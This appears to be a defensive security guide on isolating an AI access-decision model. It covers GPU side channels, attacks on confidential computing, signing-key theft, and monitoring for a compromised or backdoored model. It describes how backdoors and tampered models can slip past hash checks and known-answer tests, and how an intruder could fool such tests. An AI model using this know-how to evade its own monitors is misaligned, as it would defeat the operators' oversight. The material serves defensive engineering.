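Some attacks don't need an escape, because programs leave behind data that other programs can read. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination that failed to protect local memory, a small, fast area that programs use during calculations. An attacker in a different process or container could read what a language model had left there and reconstruct its answers to another user. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker's program had to be running on the same machine while the model was answering. The reconstruction was good but imperfect, and sometimes produced "Facebook" where the model had written another company's name, according to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*.

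The main remedy is the GPU maker's update. On Debian Linux, version 20240610-1 of the firmware package contains the fix, but Freexian's *CVE-2023-4969* lists an older Debian release, "bookworm", as vulnerable. Programmers can also make each GPU program clear its local memory before it finishes. They then have to check that the compiler hasn't removed the clearing instructions as unnecessary.

Main memory has a similar problem. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) planted unique markers in prompts and later searched a copy of the host's memory for them. With Qwen3.5-9B running partly on a GPU, the search found nine markers after one request and all sixteen after two more. In another test, prompts from 11 of 12 earlier users were still recoverable. Clearing memory removed some of the leftover data, but not all of it.

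An attacker needs control of the host to read its memory, and can get it by escaping from a container. The prompts a gatekeeper leaves in memory are access requests, so they show who asked for what and may contain pasted passwords. Running the gatekeeper on a dedicated machine prevents other customers' programs from reading those prompts.

### Dividing one GPU

A small gatekeeper may use only a fraction of a large GPU. Nvidia's MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) feature divides a card into partitions, each with its own processing units and memory, so several customers can use it at once. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites earlier work that found partitions still shared a cache of memory addresses and two programs could communicate through it.

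Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that partitions also share a pool of counters in the GH200, a module that combines an Nvidia processor and GPU. The counters track how often the GPU reads each 64-kilobyte page of the processor's memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves that page into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. A program that touches roughly 360 to 380 pages uses up the pool and displaces a counter used by a program in another partition. The second program's page then moves late, and that program can measure the delay.

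Two cooperating programs can use this to send messages, with a delay for 1 and no delay for 0. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits a second between partitions, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. They also spied on a neighbour that wasn't cooperating. By measuring how the shared driver's work delayed page moves, they could identify the neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the length of its prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average.

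Nvidia acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It says the leaked information is coarse and that customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink.

Nvidia's position seems reasonable when the threat is spying on a gatekeeper, since the length of a request reveals little. It is less convincing if an attacker already has code inside the inference server and wants to get data out. At 8,500 bits a second, a 16-gigabyte model would take about 174 days to transfer, but a 50-megabyte fine-tuning file would take 13 hours and a 256-bit key a thirtieth of a second. No firewall would detect the transfer. Renting the next partition to strangers would therefore undo part of the protection an organisation gained by cutting the gatekeeper off from the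 internet.

Partitions also share a driver. On the GH200, the best separation Nvidia offers is a container for each partition, and all the containers use the host's driver. Customers can't each have a virtual machine with its own driver, because Nvidia doesn't support this on Arm processors such as the GH200's. Giving the gatekeeper a whole GPU avoids these leaks and also prevents Rowhammer attacks that start from a neighbour's program.

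### Confidential computing step by step

All these boundaries assume that the host is honest. Whoever controls the host, whether a cloud company's administrator or an attacker who has escaped from a container, can normally read everything that runs on it. Confidential computing tries to protect the gatekeeper even then. It works in five steps:

1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The host can still start and stop the virtual machine but sees only encrypted data.
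2. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of its initial software.
3. **Attestation.** The chip puts the hash and its own firmware versions in a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. **Verification.** A separate machine, the verifier, checks the signature, the certificate and the firmware versions, and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If the model runs on a GPU, the verifier needs a report from that as well.
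5. **Delivery.** Only if every check passes does the verifier send the key that decrypts the weights.

Until the last step, the host holds only an encrypted file, so stealing its disk gains nothing. The order matters because the verifier can't take the weights back after sending the key. (An organisation can release signing keys in the same way.)

AMD has supported this kind of virtual machine, under the name SEV-SNP, since its third generation of EPYC server processors (Milan). Intel's SGX protects individual programs, and its TDX protects whole virtual machines. Arm has published a design called CCA, but Sakurai (2026) tested it in an emulator for *TEE Anchor* because no production hardware was available. Nvidia's H100 GPU has offered confidential computing since 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. In May 2025, Google announced a cloud service that combines this kind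 of virtual machine with the H100.

The slowdown depends mainly on how much data moves between the processor and the GPU, because software encrypts it on one side and decrypts it on the other. If this limited transfers to 4 gigabytes a second, loading a 16-gigabyte model would take about four seconds, and sending a 10-kilobyte access request would take a few millionths of a second. A model that decides access and fits on one GPU should therefore lose little speed once it has loaded. A larger model that constantly moves data between chips could lose much more, so an organisation needs to time its own model before committing to the hardware.

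Verification adds a delay only when the server starts. Sakurai's measurements imply that checking an Intel TDX report locally takes about 14 milliseconds, and that checking an SGX report through Microsoft's online service takes about 120 milliseconds. Producing the report and sending it to the verifier take extra time, but the total delay is negligible compared with the time needed to load the weights.

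### Physical attacks on protected memory

The encryption is weakest where data travels between the processor and the memory modules. In 2025, several research groups put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket.

Battering RAM's interposer cost less than 50 euros. It behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the memory checks. Then, as its developers told The Hacker News (2025), "with just a flip of a switch" it begins redirecting protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, warns that someone on a data centre's maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

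In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the newer DDR5 memory with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. Their attack works because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. When a program signs something, it repeatedly reads entries from a small table, and which entries it reads depends on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted value of every entry, watched which ones the program read, and worked out the key from that.

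Besides physical access, the researchers needed administrator control of the machine to steer the right data onto the module they were watching. On an Intel server with fully up-to-date security status, they extracted the key that authenticates the machine's attestation reports, which let them forge a report for any software on any computer. They also ran AI workloads without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different machine. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

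An attack published in May 2026 needs no equipment. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that someone with full control of a host with a Milan processor could install old, flawed firmware and use it to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed these keys so that old firmware couldn't impersonate new firmware. With the secret, an attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version doesn't prevent the attack.

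| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | The motherboard; a board under €50 | The ability to read and alter protected memory | Intel and AMD arranged to publish notices on 30 September 2025 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The motherboard and administrator rights; equipment under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD | Out of scope; no fix planned |
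| Attack on Milan (2026) | Full control of the host and its firmware | The secret behind AMD's attestation keys | AMD's expert saw no need for action on the last step |

Intel and AMD have never promised protection against physical attacks. SC Media reports that neither plans to fix TEE.fail, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to existing processors couldn't change the encryption. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on current servers. AMD reasoned that the final step on Milan depends on an earlier, known vulnerability. That is true, but it doesn't protect customers whose Milan servers remain open to both steps.

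The chance that someone will fit an interposer to a gatekeeper's server in a locked data centre is probably small. Forged reports are a bigger worry. An attacker can buy a similar server, extract its key at home, and use the key to forge a report that the server is running the approved software. They can then ask the verifier for the gatekeeper's weights. Guarding the real server more closely would not prevent this.

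The verifier can prevent it by also checking which machine is making the request. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the attestation key to it, so a report forged with the attacker's own chip has the wrong identifier. Sakurai proposed that organisations sign certificates for the chips they own, and found that checking one added about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme, and AMD offers one intended for cloud companies. An organisation with two gatekeeper servers can skip these extra certificates and give the verifier a list of the two identifiers.

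A list of approved chips doesn't help if the attacker controls the organisation's own Milan server, because the forged report would then have an approved identifier. Leaving all Milan chips off the list is safer.

### What attestation can't show

Attestation shows that approved software started on a particular kind of chip, but not whether that software is secure. If a protected virtual machine ran a version of LiteLLM with the SQL injection flaw, its attestation report would be valid, and an attacker could still send it the same malicious request. The processor would decrypt the database for the attacker as for any other user. Likewise, a model with a backdoor has the same hash every time it loads, so checking the hash would not reveal the backdoor.

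The hash also doesn't reflect changes made in memory after startup. Even some early inputs can go unmeasured. Shen and Qin cite an attack, BadAML, in which a hostile host used unmeasured hardware-description tables to insert code into a protected virtual machine.

The list of approved hashes therefore needs as much care as the software. When someone discovers a serious flaw in a release, the organisation has to remove that release's hash, or the verifier will keep sending weights to servers that attackers know how to break into. Staff need to upgrade every server before removing the old hash, because a server that restarts on the old release could otherwise fail to get its weights, but they need to remove it soon afterwards. The verifier is also part of the trusted computing base, since anyone who can edit its list can approve their own software.

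### A reference deployment

An AI system that can grant access to payroll records or administrator accounts justifies dedicated hardware. A reasonable arrangement is two physical machines that run the inference server and almost nothing else. Each has its own GPU, so one can take over if the other fails.

The machines that run the model never run code from the people or agents whose requests the gatekeeper judges. A coding agent's commands, customers' containers and checks written by other teams all run elsewhere. The container escapes and memory leaks described above began with an attacker's program running on the victim's machine, so this rule prevents many such attacks, and it requires no special technology.

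The two machines accept requests only from the gateway and can't open connections to the internet. Malware like that in LiteLLM's compromised releases would then have no direct way to send out keys or download more code. The gatekeeper model should also fit on one machine. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that when a large model spans several racks, pieces of it travel over the network, and that in a cloud, other customers' traffic may pass through the same switches.

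The gatekeeper sends its logs through a one-way connection, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. This prevents an intruder on the log server from using the cable to reach the gatekeeper, and an intruder on the gatekeeper from using it to delete old entries. Because the receiver can't send a request for a missing entry, the gatekeeper numbers each one so that gaps are visible. An intruder could still send stolen data out through the log feed, so the feed needs a speed limit, like the one on verdicts.

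Administrators log in to these machines with separate accounts, from computers they don't use for email or browsing. Without these precautions, physical separation may give little protection. If the software that manages the whole cluster can start programs on the gatekeeper's machines, anyone who takes over a cluster administrator's account can run their own program there.

The hardware is the easiest cost to estimate. If a suitable GPU server rents for $3 an hour, two of them cost about $53,000 a year. If the gatekeeper needs only a tenth of that capacity, sharing servers would cost about $5,000 a year, so isolation adds about $48,000. At 10 million decisions a year, the full $53,000 comes to about half a cent per decision. A small model on a cheaper GPU would reduce the cost, while staff time for the separate accounts and updates would add to it.

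Users would hardly notice the delay, since a message between two machines in the same building usually takes less than a millisecond. Isolation affects maintenance more, because machines without internet access can't fetch updates. Someone has to download each one elsewhere, check it and copy it across. If this takes a week, a known flaw stays unpatched longer than it would on an ordinary server. The organisation needs a tested procedure that can deliver an urgent fix within a day.

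### When a cheaper arrangement is enough

A classifier that only adds warnings to text can run in a container on a shared machine if the organisation wrote or reviewed everything else running there. If an attacker escapes from another container and turns off the warnings, the agent loses some protection but the attacker gains no access.

When a request must pass both fixed rules and the model, a virtual machine with a whole GPU, on a host shared with other teams, is usually enough for the gatekeeper. The enforcement point and the rules need to be on a different host. This setup costs little more than a container if the organisation already has a GPU of the right size. A GPU partition is cheaper than a whole GPU, and is acceptable if all the partitions belong to the same organisation and the inference server holds no keys.

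Confidential computing is worth adding when someone else owns the machines, or when the weights are secret and many people administer the hosts. It does less for a company that runs a published model in its own locked server room, because the weights are already public and there are few outsiders to exclude. That company would probably gain more by putting the same effort into faster updates.

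## Keeping signing keys and credentials away from the model

Isolating the gatekeeper's machine achieves less if that machine also stores the key that signs access tokens, because an attacker who breaks in gets both the model and the key, which is usually the more valuable of the two.

A token issuer signs tokens with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. In the earlier worked example, an attacker who controlled the model in a "rules AND model" design could gain access for at most 400 of the 10,000 user-resource pairs. A thief with the private key could gain access for all 10,000 by signing their own tokens. Even if the model is repaired, the thief keeps that access until every enforcement point stops accepting the key.

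### Three failures in sign-in systems

The following cases come from ordinary sign-in systems with no gatekeeper model, but those systems relied on signed tokens in the same way.

In the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, attackers entered some networks through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network-management software. They used administrator rights inside victims' networks to steal the private keys that signed SAML tokens, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. A SAML token is a standard-format statement from an organisation's login server that a user has signed in, which outside services such as hosted email accept. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, warned that anyone who stole such a key could reach any of these services as any user and bypass multifactor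 login, according to Redmondmag's *FireEye Explains Nobelium Exploit of Active Directory Federation Services* (2021).

The technique dates back to at least 2017, according to a US National Security Agency warning quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. The forged tokens had valid signatures, but some were unusual in other ways. CISA told investigators to look for tokens that lasted 24 hours, when most organisations allow one hour, or that had no matching login by the user.

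In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several investigators link to China, read email at the US State and Commerce departments. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group had forged tokens with a private key Microsoft created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had begun listing the public keys for its consumer and business systems in one place without properly updating its software to tell them apart. Business email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

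Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, but that year it stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to the process. Staff had no automatic alerts about the age of the remaining keys. Microsoft later investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it named a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, as the most probable source, but it never found a dump that contained the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

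An attacker could have exploited the 2025 flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, without stealing a key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used to act on a user's behalf when communicating with each other. Microsoft signed each Actor token, but the message that named the user was unsigned, so whoever held the token could name anyone. An old programming interface also failed to check which customer the token came from. With a token from his own test account, Mollema could have acted as an administrator for any other customer, except probably those in separate national clouds.

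Actor tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and issuing one left no log entry. An intruder could also have read a customer's directory of users and settings without leaving a trace there, although changes usually left one. Microsoft found no abuse in its own records, but customers have little means of confirming this. Microsoft's public notice said only that customers needed to take no action, and SecurityWeek criticised it for disguising how serious the flaw was.

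| Case | What failed | How people found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Attackers copied victims' private signing keys | Microsoft noticed odd tokens with valid customer signatures | CISA ordered US agencies to disconnect the affected software and advised victims to treat their whole identity system as compromised |
| Storm-0558 (2023) | An old key stayed valid, and business email accepted a consumer key | State Department staff noticed unusual mailbox access, using a log that came only with a premium licence | Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the check and replaced other signing keys |
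| Entra ID (2025) | An interface didn't check which customer a token belonged to | Mollema found it while preparing conference talks | Microsoft fixed the check within three days and later restricted the tokens to its own services |

Better key storage might have prevented the thefts behind the first two cases, but it would not have helped with Entra ID, where the signature was genuine and the receiving service skipped a check. In November 2023, NIST responded to incidents of this kind by adding a requirement on tokens and signing keys to its catalogue of security measures. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) gives draft guidance on how US agencies and their cloud suppliers should meet that requirement. Much of the guidance also suits an organisation that runs its own gatekeeper.

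### A signing service between the model and the key

The gatekeeper's inference server doesn't need a signing key, because it only has to give a verdict. A separate signing service, on a different machine, can turn the verdict into a token:

1. The enforcement point numbers each request and sends one copy to the gatekeeper and another to the signing service.
2. The inference server sends the signing service a proposed decision, which contains only the request number and "allow" or "refuse".
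3. The signing service finds its own copy of the request. It checks that the user has a current login and that the fixed rules permit this user to have this resource, either normally or as an exception.
4. If every check passes, the signing service writes a token for that resource alone, with a fixed maximum lifetime.
5. It asks a hardware security module (HSM) to sign the token, records what it has issued, and sends the token to the enforcement point.

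The enforcement point's copy of the request is essential because, if the inference server supplied the user's name and the resource, an attacker who controlled that server could replace a payroll clerk's name with an administrator's. In this design, the attacker can approve only requests that logged-in users have made, and only within the 900 pairs that the rules allow normally or as exceptions. The signing service can also limit the number of exceptions, for example to 20 an hour, and send any beyond that to a person.

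The service should stay small. It doesn't run a model, read prompts or load plug-ins, so engineers can review all of its code. This brings it much closer to a reference monitor than the gatekeeper can be. But it will still sign a mistaken approval that falls within the limits.

### What an HSM prevents

An HSM generates the private key inside tamper-resistant hardware and never releases it in readable form. Programs send data to the HSM and get back signatures. An intruder therefore can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, as the SolarWinds attackers did.

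However, the HSM signs whatever an authorised caller submits, without checking whether it is legitimate. In the SolarWinds intrusion, the attackers put a malicious file into the company's release process, and CISA reports that the company then signed it with its own certificate. LiteLLM's pipeline also signed the malicious release of October 2026. Neither attack required copying the signing key, so an HSM would not have stopped either.

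An attacker who takes over the signing service can likewise obtain a token for any of the 10,000 pairs. With the HSM, the attacker can obtain tokens only while controlling the service, but could request thousands with future dates, one for each hour of the coming year, and use them after losing control. The organisation therefore has to replace the key after such a break-in, even though nobody copied it.

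The signing service needs its own credential to call the HSM, and anyone who copies it might also be able to request signatures. As with the gatekeeper's weights, a verifier can withhold this credential until attestation shows that the approved version of the service is running. The HSM should also accept calls only from the signing service's machine.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require a hardware security module (HSM) for US government systems where a failure would do the most harm. For systems in the middle category of harm, they would also accept a secure chip inside the server or confidential computing. They warn that confidential computing has a larger attack surface than dedicated hardware, and TEE.fail is one example of an attack on it.

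The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional HSMs may not be practical at the scale of the largest cloud companies, but a single organisation is unlikely to have this problem. Ten million decisions a year is about one every three seconds, and even a modest HSM can usually produce many signatures a second.

### Credentials for other services

A coding agent or gatekeeper may also need data from a repository, a database or another company's model. If the model process holds the credentials for these services, an attacker who takes it over gets them all. The organisation can instead put a small program, often called a credential broker, between the model process and the services. When the model process requests a named file, the broker checks the request against fixed rules, adds the credential and returns only the file.

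The attacker can still misuse the broker to read whatever the rules permit, but can't steal the password and use it elsewhere. The broker also has to remove credentials from error messages and replies, or the credentials may end up in the model's input and then in its logs.

Agents complicate these rules because they act for someone else. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that organisations need to work out how an agent's permissions relate to those of the person who gave it the task, and when to involve a human. A cautious approach is to give each agent its own short-lived token that names both the agent and the user and allows only what the task requires. An agent using the user's own token could reach everything the user can, and the log would not show which of them had acted.

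### Limits on tokens and keys

Organisations often combine several limits on tokens and keys, but some of these limits protect only against the theft of a single token, and a thief who has the signing key can ignore them.

| Measure | If an attacker steals one token | If an attacker steals the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Access ends when the token expires | No help, because the thief can sign a new token |
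| Narrow scope | The token opens only one resource | No help, because the thief chooses the scope |
| Token tied to the user's device | The token fails on other devices | Little help, because the thief can name their own device |
| Separate keys for each purpose | No help | The key opens only one group of resources |
| Regular key rotation | Little help | Access ends at the next rotation, unless the thief gets the new key too |
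| Record of every token issued | The organisation can cancel the token | Enforcement points reject tokens that aren't in the record |

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last no more than an hour, and suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications. If 1,000 people each work for eight hours, the signing service issues 8,000 tokens a day with one-hour tokens and 96,000 with five-minute tokens, or about three a second during working hours. The extra load is manageable. Outages are a bigger problem, because everyone loses access within five minutes of the signing service failing instead of within an hour. Five minutes seems reasonable for payroll and administrator accounts, and an hour for most other things.

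A narrowly scoped token specifies the service it is for and what its holder may do there, such as reading one employee's record. Every service must reject tokens meant for another service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also want a wrong or missing service name to raise an alert, because legitimate software seldom makes that mistake.

Separate keys limit the damage when a key leaks. An organisation might use one key for payroll tokens, another for coding agents and a third for software releases. This works only if each enforcement point accepts the right key and no other. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses in 2023, but its email service didn't enforce the difference. By contrast, Mollema thought his attack probably couldn't have crossed from the public cloud into the national clouds, because those have their own signing keys.

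Some systems sign tokens with a single shared secret instead of a public and private key pair. Every enforcement point that can check a token can then also forge one, which is one reason to avoid shared secrets in an access system with many such points.

A record of issued tokens is the strongest of these defences against a stolen key. The signing service stores each token's number and a hash of its contents, and the enforcement point checks both before it grants access. If it checked only the number, a thief could put a genuine number in a forged token. Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on such records as far as possible, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Users of Amazon's cloud service instead sign each request with a narrowly limited key, so an intercepted signature can authorise only the action in that request.

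The lookup adds a short delay to every access, and if the database fails, nobody can get in. It also doesn't work with outside services that can't consult the record. But for an organisation whose gatekeeper controls a single gateway, the record could replace signed tokens. The gateway would give each user a long random number and look it up each time. There would be no signing key to steal, though someone who could write to the database could still add a false session.

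### Rotation and revocation

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects theft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid propose a maximum lifetime of 30 days for a cloud company's key that covers several customers, three months for one that covers a single customer, and a year for a key on an organisation's own premises. A thief who copies a key at a random moment could use it for about 15 days on average under the 30-day limit, and about six months under the one-year limit.

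Rotating signing keys in the right order avoids locking anyone out. The HSM creates the new key, and the organisation publishes the public half. Once every enforcement point has that half, the signing service starts signing with the new key. Enforcement points keep accepting tokens signed with the old key until the last one expires, which takes an hour if tokens last an hour. Staff then remove the old public half and destroy the private half, including any backups.

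The 2016 key could not have opened anyone's email in 2023 if Microsoft had kept to such a schedule. But nobody knows how Storm-0558 took the key, so the group might have been able to take its replacement the same way.

Revocation withdraws a key immediately and invalidates every token signed with it, so all users need new tokens at once. However, it takes effect at each enforcement point only when that point receives the update, and one that stores its list of public keys for a day could go on accepting forged tokens for a day. Microsoft had to revoke the 2016 key and also clear stored data in several other systems. Storm-0558 began phishing the same mailboxes almost immediately afterwards, which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working.

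Someone also has to carry out each planned revocation. LiteLLM's staff marked a leaked master key for revocation in May 2026, but it was still valid when an attacker used it in October. An inventory that lists an owner and expiry date for each key makes a missed revocation easier to notice.

The list of accepted public keys needs as much protection as the private keys. An attacker who can add their own public key to the list can sign tokens the system will accept, without stealing a private key. CISA believes the SolarWinds attackers used a similar method in at least one case, by making a victim's systems trust an additional login server. Changes to the list should require two people's approval, or come only from an automated rotation program that can't add keys from outside the HSM.

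### Threshold signing

Threshold signing divides a private key among several machines so that no machine can sign alone. In a two-of-three scheme, any two of the three machines can sign together, and the complete key never has to exist in one place.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point doesn't. Let the private key be k = 7, choose a random slope of 3, and do all arithmetic modulo 11 (keeping only the remainder after division by 11). The line is

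f(x) = 7 + 3x

and the three signers receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. The key is the value at x = 0. Signers 1 and 2 could find it by calculating 2f(1) − f(2) = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Signer 1's share alone is consistent with every possible key.

The signers don't reveal their shares. Suppose the software converts the token into the number h = 4. Signer 1 multiplies h by its share and gets 40, or 7 modulo 11, and signer 2 gets 8. Combining these in the same way gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. The complete key would have produced the same signature, since k × h = 7 × 4 = 28, which is also 6 modulo 11. With numbers this simple, anyone could recover the key by division, so real schemes use mathematical objects for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

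Let p be the probability that an attacker compromises a given signer in a year. If the three signers fail independently, the attacker gets at least two with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 5%, this is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single signer. But the signers may share a weakness, such as a software flaw or an administrator. If there is a 2% chance that a shared weakness exposes all three, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%.

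Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness, so adding signers doesn't help much. A three-of-five scheme would reduce the total only to about 2.1%, while halving the chance of a shared weakness to 1% would reduce it to about 1.7% with the original three signers. These probabilities are illustrative, since few organisations could estimate them well, but the money is probably better spent on giving the signers different administrators and software than on adding more signers.

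Each signer also has to check the request independently. If all three sign whatever one signing service sends them, an attacker needs to compromise only that service. LiteLLM's two release approvals had a similar weakness in October 2026, because one stolen token led the attacker to both.

A simpler alternative is to require an ordinary signature from each of two separate HSMs. This uses standard equipment, but every enforcement point has to check both signatures. A threshold scheme produces one signature, which enforcement points can often check with their existing software. Either arrangement is probably excessive for a coding agent's routine commands, but makes more sense for tokens that grant administrator access and for changes to the list of accepted public keys.

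### Delay, lockout and emergency access

Signing adds little delay. An HSM in the same building might take a few milliseconds, and signers in different cities might add several tens of milliseconds. Many gatekeeper models take longer than that to reach a decision.

Lockout is a more serious drawback. If each signer is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, a system with one signer can't sign for about 88 hours a year. With three signers, any two of which are enough, that falls to less than three hours. It rises to about 260 hours if all three must sign. A two-of-three scheme is therefore more secure and more available than a single signer, provided that the three don't depend on the same network or power supply.

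If an HSM breaks and its signing key is lost, the organisation can create a new key, publish its public half and ask users to sign in again. A second HSM can hold a different key that the enforcement points already accept, so nobody has to copy a private key between machines. Keys that decrypt stored data do need a well-protected backup, because if the only copy of the key to the gatekeeper's encrypted weights is lost, so are the weights.

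A few people also need a way in when the gatekeeper, the signing service or the HSM fails. Their emergency accounts can't rely on tokens from the broken system, so each needs an independent login, such as a physical security key in a safe. Anyone who steals one of these logins bypasses every other protection. The accounts should therefore only be able to restart services, revoke keys and restore the rules, and not, for example, open payroll records. The risk is lower if two people have to open the safe, every use alerts others, and staff replace the credentials afterwards. Staff also need to practise using the accounts, because one that nobody has tried for two years may not work.

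Operator error can undo much of this protection, as it did when Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage. After a failed rotation, it is safer to automate the process, test it on a copy of the system and keep the old key available for a short, fixed period in case the new one fails. Where people still handle keys by hand, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that at least two take part, although this gives busy staff another reason to postpone a rotation.

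## Detecting compromise, failing safely and recovering

Keeping keys away from the gatekeeper limits what an intruder can do with it, but the intruder stays until someone notices. Even an accidental fault can go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's inference service that stopped models from choosing their most likely words. It went undetected for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

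### Test requests with known answers

Test requests with known answers can reveal more than a complete collapse in accuracy if the organisation counts the mistakes. Suppose a healthy model wrongly approves 17% of forbidden requests, as Claude Code's reviewer did on real cases. In a test of 200 forbidden requests, the expected number of misses is

200 × 0.17 = 34

with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 5.3

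A run with 39 misses is therefore unremarkable. A run with 60 is almost five standard deviations above the average, and a healthy model would have that many misses in fewer than one run in 100,000. If the organisation tests daily and sets the alarm at 50 misses, it can expect about one false alarm a year. But if the model's miss rate rose only to 20%, the alarm would sound on only about one day in twenty. Adding up a month of results would reveal that smaller increase.

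The organisation has to measure the normal miss rate itself, because Anthropic's 17% came from only 52 cases. The true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and at 30% an uncompromised model would miss 60 of the 200 requests. The jump is clear evidence only if the approved model missed about 34 of 200 similar requests.

This calculation assumes new requests in each run. If the organisation repeats the same 200, a healthy model should miss nearly the same ones every time, so even a few changed answers need an explanation. Repeated tests are more sensitive, but an intruder can learn to recognise them and answer them correctly. It is safer to use both new and repeated tests and send them by the same route as real requests.

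If the model has a backdoor and none of the tests contains the trigger, the expected number of misses is still 34.

Some changes alter the model's internal numbers but not its verdicts on the tests. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, run a fixed text through the model and compare the last layer's output with a stored copy. They tried 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten model versions. With a 200-token text, the check caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time when run after every prompt. A one-token text added less time but caught only 8% to 48%. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text.

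This kind of check might catch a *TFL*-style attack, which changes only the answers to chosen requests, because it looks for altered numbers rather than wrong answers. An intruder who controls the server could still defeat the check by returning the stored copy.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues apply a similar idea to models that customers reach through a provider in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They send the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the provider reports for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate, so the method compares averages over several samples. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test using algebra questions. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, report these probabilities.

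The method also detects harmless changes and can't distinguish them from an attack. At one provider, Fireworks, Chauvin and colleagues found nine likely changes over a combined 4.1 years of tracking. Staff have to match each alarm to an approved update, which is difficult if the provider doesn't announce its updates. Because these checks compare the model with an earlier version, they miss a backdoor that was there from the start.

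### Re-running decisions on a clean machine

A second machine with a clean copy of the model can repeat a sample of the gatekeeper's decisions. Like the signing service, it needs its own copy of each request from the enforcement point.

Two machines that are working correctly can give different answers to the same input. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and because they round each result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different replies. An access decision is much shorter than these replies, but a borderline one could still change.

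Karvonen and colleagues give both machines the same random seed, after which more than 98% of the tokens match. They could then detect a model compressed to four bits per weight with almost perfect accuracy from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which would mean thousands of decisions for a gatekeeper that answers in one word. But a single "allow" justifies an investigation if the clean copy clearly refuses the same request.

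The calculation can also be reproduced exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-for-bit identical results by fixing the type of GPU, the weights, the software versions, the way the work was divided among GPUs and the number of requests processed together. Only that last number changes while the server runs, so logging it adds almost no overhead. The exceptions were some models with compressed integer weights, whose results varied from run to run. An organisation that owns both machines can meet these conditions more easily than one that must rely on a provider's records.

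If a fraction p of the decisions is false and the organisation re-runs k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 long requests a day, on a model using 100 billion weights at a time, would take about three server processors, or at least 30 if they must reproduce a GPU's rounding.

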